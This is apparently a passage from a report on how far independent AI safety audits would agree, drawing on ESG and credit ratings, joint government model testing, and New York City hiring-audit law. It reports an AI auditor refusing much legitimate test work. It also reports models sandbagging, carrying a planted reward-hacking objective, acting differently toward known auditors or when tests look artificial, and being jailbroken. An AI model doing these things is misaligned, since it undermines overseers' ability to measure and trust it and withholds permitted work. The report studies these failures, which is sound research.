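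Giving the teams clean data seems to have helped more, although the fall in variance was not statistically significant and some extreme estimates remained. The teams' experience and background did not predict their estimates, though Huntington-Klein and Portner cite other studies in which better or more experienced teams agreed more. Peer review between rounds had no consistent effect either, but revision was optional and most teams chose not to revise. A trial with food inspectors, described later, used a more intensive form of peer review.

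For AI auditing, this suggests that a mandated method could fail if it existed only as written instructions. The regulator might also have to supply the test materials or check how auditors applied the instructions.

### Why ratings of corporate responsibility diverge

The analysts in these studies had little to lose if their results differed from everyone else's. Rating agencies have more at stake because they sell their judgments, and several use their own methods to rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A company in one agency's top 10% could be rated below average by another.

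To find out why, they first sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying, and gave each company a score per category from each agency. They then estimated how much weight each agency puts on each category by finding the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. This let them split the gap between two agencies' ratings of a company into parts:

- Scope is the part due to categories that only one of the agencies covers.
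- Measurement is the part due to different scores in the categories they share, calculated with the same weights for both.
- Weight is the remainder, which arises because the agencies weight the shared categories differently.

Suppose one agency scores a company at 1.0 on labor practices and another scores it at −0.5. The first gives this category a weight of 0.5, the second gives it 0.3, and the common weight is 0.4. The first agency also scores lobbying, at 0.5 with a weight of 0.6, and the second ignores it. The first agency's rating is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80 and the second's is −0.15, a gap of 0.95. Scope accounts for 0.30 of the gap, which is the weighted lobbying score. Measurement accounts for 0.60, which is the 1.5-point difference in labor scores times the common weight of 0.4. Weight accounts for the remaining 0.05.

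Across the real ratings, measurement contributed 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weight 6%. Under an alternative statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight remained minor. "Measurement" is broader here than in the list of levels at which auditors can differ, because it includes the choice of procedure. For example, one agency might judge labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. The disagreement between Auditors A and B would also count as measurement.

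Berg and colleagues point out that the weights in ESG ratings would be the easiest thing to align, but aligning them would achieve little. The closest equivalent in an AI audit is combining separate findings into an overall opinion. Illinois could define "substantially complied" fairly easily, but if AI audits resemble ESG ratings, most of the disagreement between auditors would remain.

The agencies also showed a halo effect. An agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, and this tendency explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. The cause may be that agencies assign analysts to companies instead of topics. An audit team that spends months inside one AI developer could easily form an overall impression that affects its scores in the same way.

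### Why credit ratings agree

No law dictates how a credit rating agency must model risk, but Berg and colleagues put the correlation between credit ratings at 0.99. This is only a rough figure, which they calculated as an illustration by converting letter grades from a 1998 paper into numbers, but it is still far above the 0.54 they found for ESG ratings. A high correlation can also hide differences in strictness. If one agency graded every company exactly one notch below another, the correlation would be perfect, but a company that just made the cutoff for a safe investment with the more lenient agency would miss it with the stricter one.

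One explanation is that credit agencies all predict the same clear-cut event, a company defaulting on its debts. Investors can also check the predictions against actual defaults across many companies. They would have a reason to stop relying on an agency if companies with its top grade defaulted more often than those with its middle grade. ESG performance has no such event, and ESG raters are partly selling their own interpretation of the term.

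But raters can disagree even about facts that are easy to check. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the correlation between ESG agencies on this point was only 0.59. An agency probably loses few customers over a mistake like that. Outcomes may bring raters into agreement only when someone compares the ratings with them and a poor record harms the rater.

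Credit agencies also start from similar data, because financial reporting standards have converged over the past century, while ESG disclosure is often voluntary. Similar data may matter for ESG ratings too. Two of the six, KLD and MSCI, came from the same provider and probably relied on very similar data, and measurement contributed only 17% of the divergence between them, compared with 56% on average.

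Some of the agreement among credit rating agencies may be copying. Lugo, Croce and Faff (2015), in *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies*, studied downgrades of mortgage-backed securities after the subprime crisis. Moody's and S&P downgraded a security sooner if the other had already done so or rated it more severely. They reacted less to Fitch, the smallest of the three, even though it was on average the first to downgrade. If the agencies had only been reacting to the same news, which rival had downgraded should have mattered less.

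The agencies also share an incentive to keep their ratings close together. Kraemer, Klusak and Vu (2020), in *First-mover disadvantage*, examined ratings of 102 governments. When S&P was the first to downgrade a government, each notch of the downgrade raised by 2.4% the probability that the government would cancel its contract with S&P. An agency that fears losing clients has a reason to wait for its rivals to downgrade first, and ratings that move together because of this can all be too generous.

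Credit rating agencies probably agree in large part because they are all trying to predict default. But credit and ESG ratings also differ in their data and in who pays for them, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributes.

### Which of these conditions does an AI safety audit meet?

| | Credit ratings | ESG ratings | AI safety audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A defined event to predict** | Default | None | Partly; safety plans name dangers, but each developer sets its own thresholds |
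| **Outcomes that show who was right** | Yes, over many companies | Rarely | For common failures, but hardly ever for catastrophes |
| **Shared data** | Standardized financial reports | Uneven disclosure | The developer's records, plus whatever tests the auditor runs |
| **Opportunity to copy** | High | Some | Limited while each developer has one auditor and many reports stay private |
| **Who pays** | The rated company | Investors | Usually the audited developer |

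AI auditors mostly lack the feedback that credit raters get. Suppose a rater gives 1,000 companies a 0.1% chance of defaulting each year when the true figure is 1%. About ten will default in the first year instead of one, and the mistake will be obvious. Now suppose auditors make the same mistake about the yearly risk of a catastrophe at each of ten AI developers. If the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, compared with 90% if the auditors had been right. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that their audits were sound. And if an auditor's warning leads a developer to add safeguards, nobody may find out whether the danger was real.

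The many-analysts studies, like AI audits, let people choose their own methods, but their figures don't carry over directly. The teams shared a dataset, while auditors gather much of their own evidence, which should make auditors disagree more. However, the teams were often looking for small effects in messy data. Confirming that a developer ran a promised test before release is much easier, and two auditors should usually agree on the answer.

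ESG ratings are probably the closer comparison when auditors assess whether a company is "safe" overall, because each auditor must decide what "safe" covers. A published safety plan narrows the scope but leaves most of the measurement to the auditor.

The credit analogy works best for failures that happen often and in public. If an auditor reports that a safeguard blocks dangerous requests and users get around it within a week, everyone can see the mistake, and such cases could form a track record over many models. Auditors might therefore agree about everyday safeguards well before they agree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because they have little evidence on that question beyond their own tests.

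## How far do tests of the same AI model agree?

To test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, an auditor picks a set of tasks, chooses the prompts, tools and computing budget used to draw out the model's abilities, and decides how many attempts to allow. The auditor then grades the results and compares the score with a threshold. Each choice can change the score, in some cases by enough to change the finding.

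Much of the evidence on how far tests of the same model agree comes from governments that tested models together. A network of AI safety institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the EU, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has run joint tests since 2024. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its largest exercise so far. The UK and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave hacking tasks to two openly available models, labeled E and F, and changed one test setting at a time. Other members tested how two more models, A and B, handled fraud and private data. The European Commission's account of the exercise, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, dates from July 2025. Today's models are much more capable, so the same changes might now have larger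 or smaller effects.

### The tasks

The hacking tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level exercises, and Intercode, a set of 79 that proved much easier. With standard prompts, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of task set affected the score more than any other choice the testers examined.

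Suppose a developer's safety plan calls for stronger safeguards once a model succeeds at half of a set of hacking tasks. An auditor who used Intercode would report that both models had reached that threshold, and an auditor who used Cybench would report that neither had come close. The auditors would agree that E is better at hacking, which may be enough for a customer choosing between models. But the plan's threshold is a score, so they would still disagree about whether the developer has to strengthen its safeguards.

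The format of the tasks may matter as much as their difficulty. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an earlier joint exercise that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Its tasks were conversations, and the best pass rates were about 99%. When the network later gave models tools and asked them to act, the best overall pass rate in any language was about 57%. Seah and colleagues caution that the models and topics also differed, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

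Some tasks are broken. The instructions for one Intercode task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test environment couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search for problems like these matched 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A match doesn't prove that the problem caused the failure, but an auditor who repaired the environment before testing might report a noticeably higher score, especially for Model F. Broken tasks also occur outside hacking tests. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, experts found that about 3% of the science problems they sampled had wrong reference answers or could not be solved as stated.

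### Prompts, tools and budget

The clearest comparison of testers is also the oldest. In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and on a reading test with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0), which shows how readily a model makes up answers:

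| Institute | Math score | Reading score | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| **UK** | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic instructions, no examples |
| **US** | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The reading scores differ by more than nine points, although the UK and US margins of error were under half a point. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts, and the US team had spent extra time improving its own, so the gap was not due to a mistake. The US figure is probably the most informative about what the model can do at its best, while the UK or Singapore figure may be closer to how it performs for a user who types a plain request.

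Prompts mattered less in the hacking exercise. Two rewritten prompts lowered Model E's Intercode score from 67.5% to about 62% and 63%, and Model F's from 56.5% to about 56% and 51%, but the testers found no statistically significant effect. Removing one of the models' programming tools had no significant effect either, because the models found another way to run the same commands. The software was still installed on the machine, so this was a mild test. Auditor A made a much bigger change by giving the model no tools at all.

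The testers also varied how many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) each attempt could use. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely raised scores. But an auditor who set a much lower limit could have badly underestimated both models, because neither would have scored much above 5% on Cybench with 150,000 tokens. More capable models may benefit more from higher limits. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guidance for third-party evaluators, cites UK work in which higher limits led to higher success rates on cyber tasks.

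Fixing the settings may not make test results consistent across models. When the testers raised temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. Seah and colleagues suspect that other settings had already limited Model F's randomness. A regulator that required the same temperature for every model could therefore handicap one developer's model and not another's.

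Two auditors may be testing different versions of the same model. NAAIMES warns that cloud providers can serve the same model with "materially different capabilities", for example because one provider has compressed it to save money. Developers also update models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks.

To catch a degraded copy of the model, NAAIMES advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's scores or other published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible, but an auditor who looks for bugs only after a surprising result will tend to correct errors that move the score away from the developer's and miss those that move it closer. If all auditors did this, their results would agree more with each other and with the developer's, whether or not the developer's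 were right.

### The attempts

Setting a model's temperature to zero reduces the randomness in its answers but does not remove it. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), a test of questions about Mexican regulations, repeated its runs at that setting. The same model repeated its answer word for word on only 5% to 30% of the questions. Its verdicts varied less, changing across three runs on 3% of questions for one model and 8% for the least stable model.

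Hacking results vary more. Over ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model E sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 39 tasks, and Model F on 45. If one auditor counted a task as solved when the model succeeded at least once, and another only when it succeeded all ten times, their scores from the same runs would differ by 49 percentage points for Model E and 57 for Model F. The first count suits an attacker who can easily keep trying, and the second suits a company that wants to know whether it can rely on the model.

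### The graders

People can't read every answer in a large test, so auditors increasingly use another AI model to grade the answers. The fraud and privacy part of the joint exercise compared two AI judges with human graders on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. In some cases, a model began to carry out a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for partly complying, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task. In Mandarin, though, both judges were stricter than the humans.

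The human grades were not a consistent standard either. Seah and colleagues report that one person sometimes saw harm where another did not, and that some graders marked unclear cases as impossible to assess while others chose a verdict anyway. Graders might disagree, for example, about whether it is unsafe for a model to send someone's personal data to their doctor without removing the name. Because different institutes graded different languages, some of the apparent differences in safety between languages may reflect differences between graders. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* gives the same reason for grading differences in a follow-up exercise, noting that people and automated graders can hold different opinions about a task and its context.

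Agreement is better when the question is narrower. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), people checked an automated grader of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. When they judged its final scores on a sample of 19, their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.77. For one intermediate step, where almost all cases fell into one category, kappa was 0.34 despite 83% agreement.

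Auditors can also approve similar shares of cases while disagreeing about which ones should pass. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three AI auditors checked whether reviews expressed the opinions they were supposed to contain, and approved 77%, 74% and 73%. Their kappas of roughly 0.6 imply that any two of them disagreed on about one item in seven. This hardly matters for a pass or fail based on the total, but a company that has to fix each failure would get different lists from two auditors.

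Using several graders doesn't remove the auditor's discretion, because someone has to decide how to combine their verdicts. The three AI auditors in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* varied widely in strictness. They flagged 29.5% of the solutions when a majority was enough and 22% when all three had to agree. AI graders can also accept claims too readily. One solution included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The AI auditor accepted this, but a human expert factored the number as 23² × 1867.

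### What counts as a pass

Even when graders agree, a pass rate can mix safety with competence. In the fraud and privacy tests, a model passed a malicious task by refusing it, but failed a harmless task if it refused or, in some cases, couldn't get the tools to work. In the English tests, the models failed to carry out around 30% of the harmless tasks. An auditor who excluded technical failures would report the model as safer from the same records.

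Incompetence can also make a model look safe. Canada's institute, which graded the Farsi tests, found that models often began harmful tasks in Farsi but could not finish them, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. France's institute concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is extremely hard to interpret and that testers should report each type of task separately. Readers would learn more from separate results, but somebody would still have to decide how many failures of each type are acceptable. NAAIMES's guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

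### When companies and teams test the same models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) did not aim for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models better. The exchange therefore gives no rate of agreement, but it shows some mistakes outside testers can make.

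In one test of Claude, OpenAI reused conversations in which its human testers had gotten OpenAI's models to break their instructions. Claude did very well. OpenAI notes that this is expected, since the testers had designed the attacks for OpenAI's models and Claude may have different weaknesses. A mandated list of attacks would have the same problem, because it would be hardest on the models used to develop it.

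In one jailbreak test, Claude did as well as o3 only after OpenAI accounted for errors by its automated grader. On a set of tests for scheming, Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering, so the result depended on a setting that any user can change. On questions designed to reveal made-up answers, Claude refused to respond up to 70% of the time. An auditor who counts false statements would rate this behavior higher than one who counts useful answers.

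The two companies agreed on some broad points. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI had found similar results internally, but it has an obvious interest in a finding that favors its reasoning models, and a shared general impression is much weaker evidence than a measured rate of agreement. Anthropic cautioned that the science of these tests is "new and far from mature" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*) and that designing the scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*).

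Another exercise from 2025 came closer to a real comparison of auditors. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it. Four teams who didn't know the objective examined the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later collection of models with planted behaviors. Two teams picked at random would therefore have had a 50% chance of reaching different findings, though that figure is very rough because it comes from four teams and one model. Unlike most comparisons of auditors, this one had a known right answer, so the disagreement can't be explained by a difference of opinion. Ordinary audits may be harder, since the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking.

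The result of such a search can depend on how much access the auditor has to the model. *AuditBench* cites a study in which black-box access, meaning sending a model prompts and reading its answers, was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Some auditors may get only black-box access, since neither California's AB 1405 nor the Illinois act guarantees access to the model itself.

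Using an AI auditor adds another source of variation. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the behavior an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background material the auditor receives. In two sets of tests for compliance with harmful requests, GPT-5.6, acting as the auditor, refused so much of the work that the only usable runs were those in which it had a real codebase to work with. A human auditor who relied on that tool without checking for refusals could mistake a test that never ran for one that found no problems.

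No published study appears to have measured how often independent auditors who choose their own methods reach the same finding about the same frontier model. This gap includes findings about biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and whether a developer has kept to its safety plan. Existing figures concern scores, graders or a single planted flaw.

### The auditor's identity

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the nonprofit AI lab Transluce and elsewhere reported that models do not treat auditors quite like other users, although auditors usually assume they do. For *User awareness in frontier models*, they gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter had the same employers but unknown names, a quarter were celebrities from other fields, and the rest were ordinary Americans. The setup was realistic because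 Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shows the model a logged-in user's email address.

The average effects were small. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI people than with ordinary users. Its estimate of its chance of solving a hard problem was 1.5 points lower, and the grades it gave to other answers were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about equally often with both groups, but it reasoned before answering them 10 percentage points more often with well-known AI people.

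Some individual effects were much larger. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's replies to borderline requests showed suspicion 7.3 points less often than for ordinary users. For the linguist Emily Bender, they showed suspicion 14 points more often. That is a gap of about 21 points between two users who sent identical requests, when sampling noise in one user's result was about 3 points. (Nothing suggests that either of them sought this treatment.)

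The researchers then tried Askell's name on 24 models from several companies. Stated confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But the effects don't follow a single pattern that an auditor could correct for. When the researchers repeated the full experiment on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, a different person's name caused the largest overall shift, and Askell's ranked 45th.

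This means two auditors can run the same test on the same model and get different results because one logged in with a work address at a famous safety organization. An auditor may not notice, because the model's written reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in under 1% of trials in the main experiment. Older models mentioned it far more often than the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

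The simplest remedy is for every auditor to use the same anonymous identity. Their results would be easier to compare, but they would all miss any behavior that appears only with particular people. The problem is probably small for clear-cut questions. In a pilot, Zhong and colleagues found no detectable effect when models judged whether a transcript showed cheating. Detailed grading instructions also closed the gap in grades in three of four versions.

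Auditors can also get different results if a model recognizes only some of their tests as tests. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) reworded test-like prompts to make them realistic and found that models' behavior changed. An auditor who builds realistic tests could therefore find worse behavior than one who builds obvious tests, even if both set out to measure the same thing.

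### Which differences would better documentation remove?

Singapore's first math score was 89.9%, more than six points below the US score, even though the two institutes had used the same worked examples. An auditor working alone would have had little reason to doubt that score, and the institutes found the cause only by sharing their code and reading the outputs together. Their software had extracted the final answers differently, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they corrected for these differences, the gap was 0.2 points.

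Good records would also expose many of the other differences, including broken tasks, unequal budgets, degraded copies of a model and telltale email addresses. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, provider, prompts, settings, number of attempts, how the attempts were combined and whether the model's safeguards were on. But evaluators still have to compare their records to correct the differences. The three institutes met every week to do this, and neither California nor Illinois requires auditors to do anything similar.

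Records may also be least detailed for the most serious risks. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute argues for openness but makes an exception for test material on biological, chemical and cyber threats and for details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing those could help attackers and let developers train their models on the test. Two auditors who disagree about a biological threshold may therefore be unable to show the public why.

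The institutes documented their prompts fully, but the nine-point gap in reading scores remained because the prompts measured different things. Scores can also differ, however well testers document their methods, if testers disagree on whether a task requires one success in ten attempts or ten, or whether a refusal counts as a success. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree that testers should state their purpose and choose settings to fit it. They have not settled what testers should prioritize, whether tests should start from a theory of how harm would occur, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. More documentation can't settle those questions, so either a regulator or each auditor must answer them.

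The network's guidance will help most with the simplest tests, since it covers automated tests that use existing questions, which would include much of what Auditor A did. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of models that use tools, expert assessments of specialized skills, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. The network plans to address models that use tools next. Until it does, an auditor who works as Auditor B did will have much less shared guidance to follow.

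## What happened when New York City and the EU required audits?

New York City and the European Union have both required independent audits of algorithms since 2023. New York requires auditors to perform a set calculation but not to reach a verdict. In the EU, auditors choose their own tests, but the law specifies what their reports must contain, including one of three possible verdicts. Although neither law was written for frontier AI, both have led to published audits that outsiders can compare.

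### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The audit covers sex and race or ethnicity, but not age or disability.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the formula:

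impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, and the men's is 1. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

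Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process harms a group, although this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty under this law and may keep using the software.

### What the formula leaves open

An employer with years of its own records may rely on an audit of those records alone or, if it gives them to the auditor, on an audit that pools data from several employers. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, for a ratio of 0.60. At a larger employer, the same software advances 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. In the pooled data, 550 of 1,100 men and 530 of 1,100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.96. The first employer could lawfully publish either figure.

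An auditor may also use test data if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule doesn't set a minimum sample size or a method for producing the test data, though the published summary must include the data's source.

The auditor must also decide how much of the hiring process to audit. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rule doesn't specify whether to audit the software alone, the whole hiring decision or something in between. If the software recommends 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, its ratio is 0.80. If recruiters then choose from those recommendations and interview 30% of all male applicants and 18% of all female applicants, the ratio for the whole process is 0.60.

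Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The auditor has to report how many people it left out for this reason, but doesn't have to estimate how they fared. In the city's own example of an audit, 170 of 390 Black applicants advance, compared with 412 of 797 white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. The race or sex of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if none of them advanced and 1.27 if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the published 0.84 doesn't show how much the missing data could change the result.

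Auditors can also choose whether to report ratios for very small groups. In the city's example, 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women advance, giving them a ratio of 0.789, the only one below 0.8. If one more woman had advanced, it would have been 0.90. Because these women make up less than 2% of the applicants, the auditor may leave out their ratio if it gives a reason and publishes the underlying numbers. The lowest remaining ratio is then 0.806. Two auditors with identical records could therefore both follow the rule and report lowest ratios on opposite sides of the four-fifths line.

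### How much the published audits varied

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

Auditors didn't even apply the formula uniformly. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. In one case, the auditor seems to have chosen the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data. The effect of that choice is easy to see in a made-up example:

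| Group | Share of applicants | Selection rate | Ratio, compared with the highest rate | Ratio, compared with the highest rate among larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 59% | 50% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| **Y** | 40% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| **Z** | 1% | 60% | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Group Y falls well short of four-fifths under one reading and just reaches it under the other. The rule lets an auditor exclude a small group's ratio but doesn't specify whether that group can serve as the comparison. This looks more like a gap in the rule than a violation. However, most of the audits with ratios above 1 came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which had its own way of combining data. The 54% figure therefore mostly reflects that firm's method and doesn't mean that half of all auditors read the formula differently.

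The choice of data probably mattered more. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the type in the rest. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator as its test data. In another, every group had the same selection rate. With enough random scores, two auditors testing any hiring software would both get ratios near 1. They would agree closely but learn nothing about how the software treats real applicants.

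In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The researchers calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if, for each ratio, everyone with missing information belonged to the group in question. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

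Several employers posted audit reports on the same vendor's tools, and many of the numbers were identical, probably because the auditor had reused one analysis of pooled data. Counting these reports as separate audits would overstate how often auditors reach the same result.

The published audits don't show how often two auditors would agree about the same software. The closest case is a matching model from the vendor Eightfold. BABL AI audited the model, and another firm, BLDS, audited Morgan Stanley's use of it. But Morgan Stanley's applicants may differ from other employers' applicants, so a gap between the two firms' ratios wouldn't show that the firms had worked differently. To measure agreement, someone would have to give both firms the same raw records and let each prepare its own audit.

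### What auditors said about their choices

A finished report seldom shows which options the auditor rejected. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues asked the people involved, interviewing 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 after sending 42 invitations.

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance barely covered how to sample a client's data, and that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, but honest auditors also have to choose a period and a set of jobs. Others described guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the researchers say the city prohibits. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

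The current rule permits a choice among lawful samples, so the city could reduce the resulting variation only by writing a more detailed rule. It could reduce the invention of demographic records by enforcing the rule it has, which that practice already breaks. An applicant reading the published ratio may be unable to tell whether it reflects a permitted choice of sample or invented records.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, and others also advised the client on how to improve the ratios. Some prepared companies for an audit by someone else, and a few certified that an audit had been done properly. Two of those who prepared companies refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice, but others saw no conflict. Some interviewees said a few employers had assigned the audit to another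 of their own departments, although the rule disqualifies anyone who works for the employer.

Because of these differences, some published reports contain little more than the required ratios, while others assess how the company manages the risk of bias. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who have published audits under the law, includes the company's governance and risk assessment in the minimum scope of an audit. A company could satisfy the city with either kind of report.

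The law set no pass mark, but people used one anyway. Nine interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients. Gerchick and colleagues also found an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its own standards, sometimes when most applicants' demographic information was missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

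The interviews show that auditors made these choices differently, but they are not enough to determine how common each practice was or how much it changed the ratios, especially since some auditors declined to take part.

### Why so few employers published an audit

In the fall of 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for audits the way a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

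Some of the 95% of employers for which no audit was found may be exempt, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, so two companies could use the same software and only one might need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has violated the law or is exempt.

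Their study therefore measures how many employers published audits, not how far auditors agree. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 13 reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Perhaps most of the software was fair by this measure. Employers with worse results may also have decided they were exempt, or withheld the audit, since a low ratio could help someone sue them. If so, the published audits would look more alike than the full set.

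Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. Much of the gap between this figure and the earlier study's comes from counting audits instead of ratios. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios independently fall below 0.8, about half of such reports will contain at least one. A city that wanted to add a pass mark would have to decide how low is too low and whether one low ratio out of 30 should fail the software.

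### Two reviews of the same audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

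The two public bodies disagreed even though they had the same documents and the same rule. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, performs these audits and so has an interest in how the city enforces the law.

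This is partly because the city's reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Many of the 146 research teams described earlier also didn't follow written instructions exactly.

The figures don't give a rate of agreement, because they count problems rather than companies. It is also unclear how many of the 17 potential violations were real. The city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it didn't agree to investigate all the potential violations. The review covers compliance and enforcement but provides no direct evidence of whether auditors would calculate the same ratio.

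Complaints were unlikely to fill the gap. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department responsible. California's AB 1405 also relies on complaints.

### What New York gained from a fixed formula

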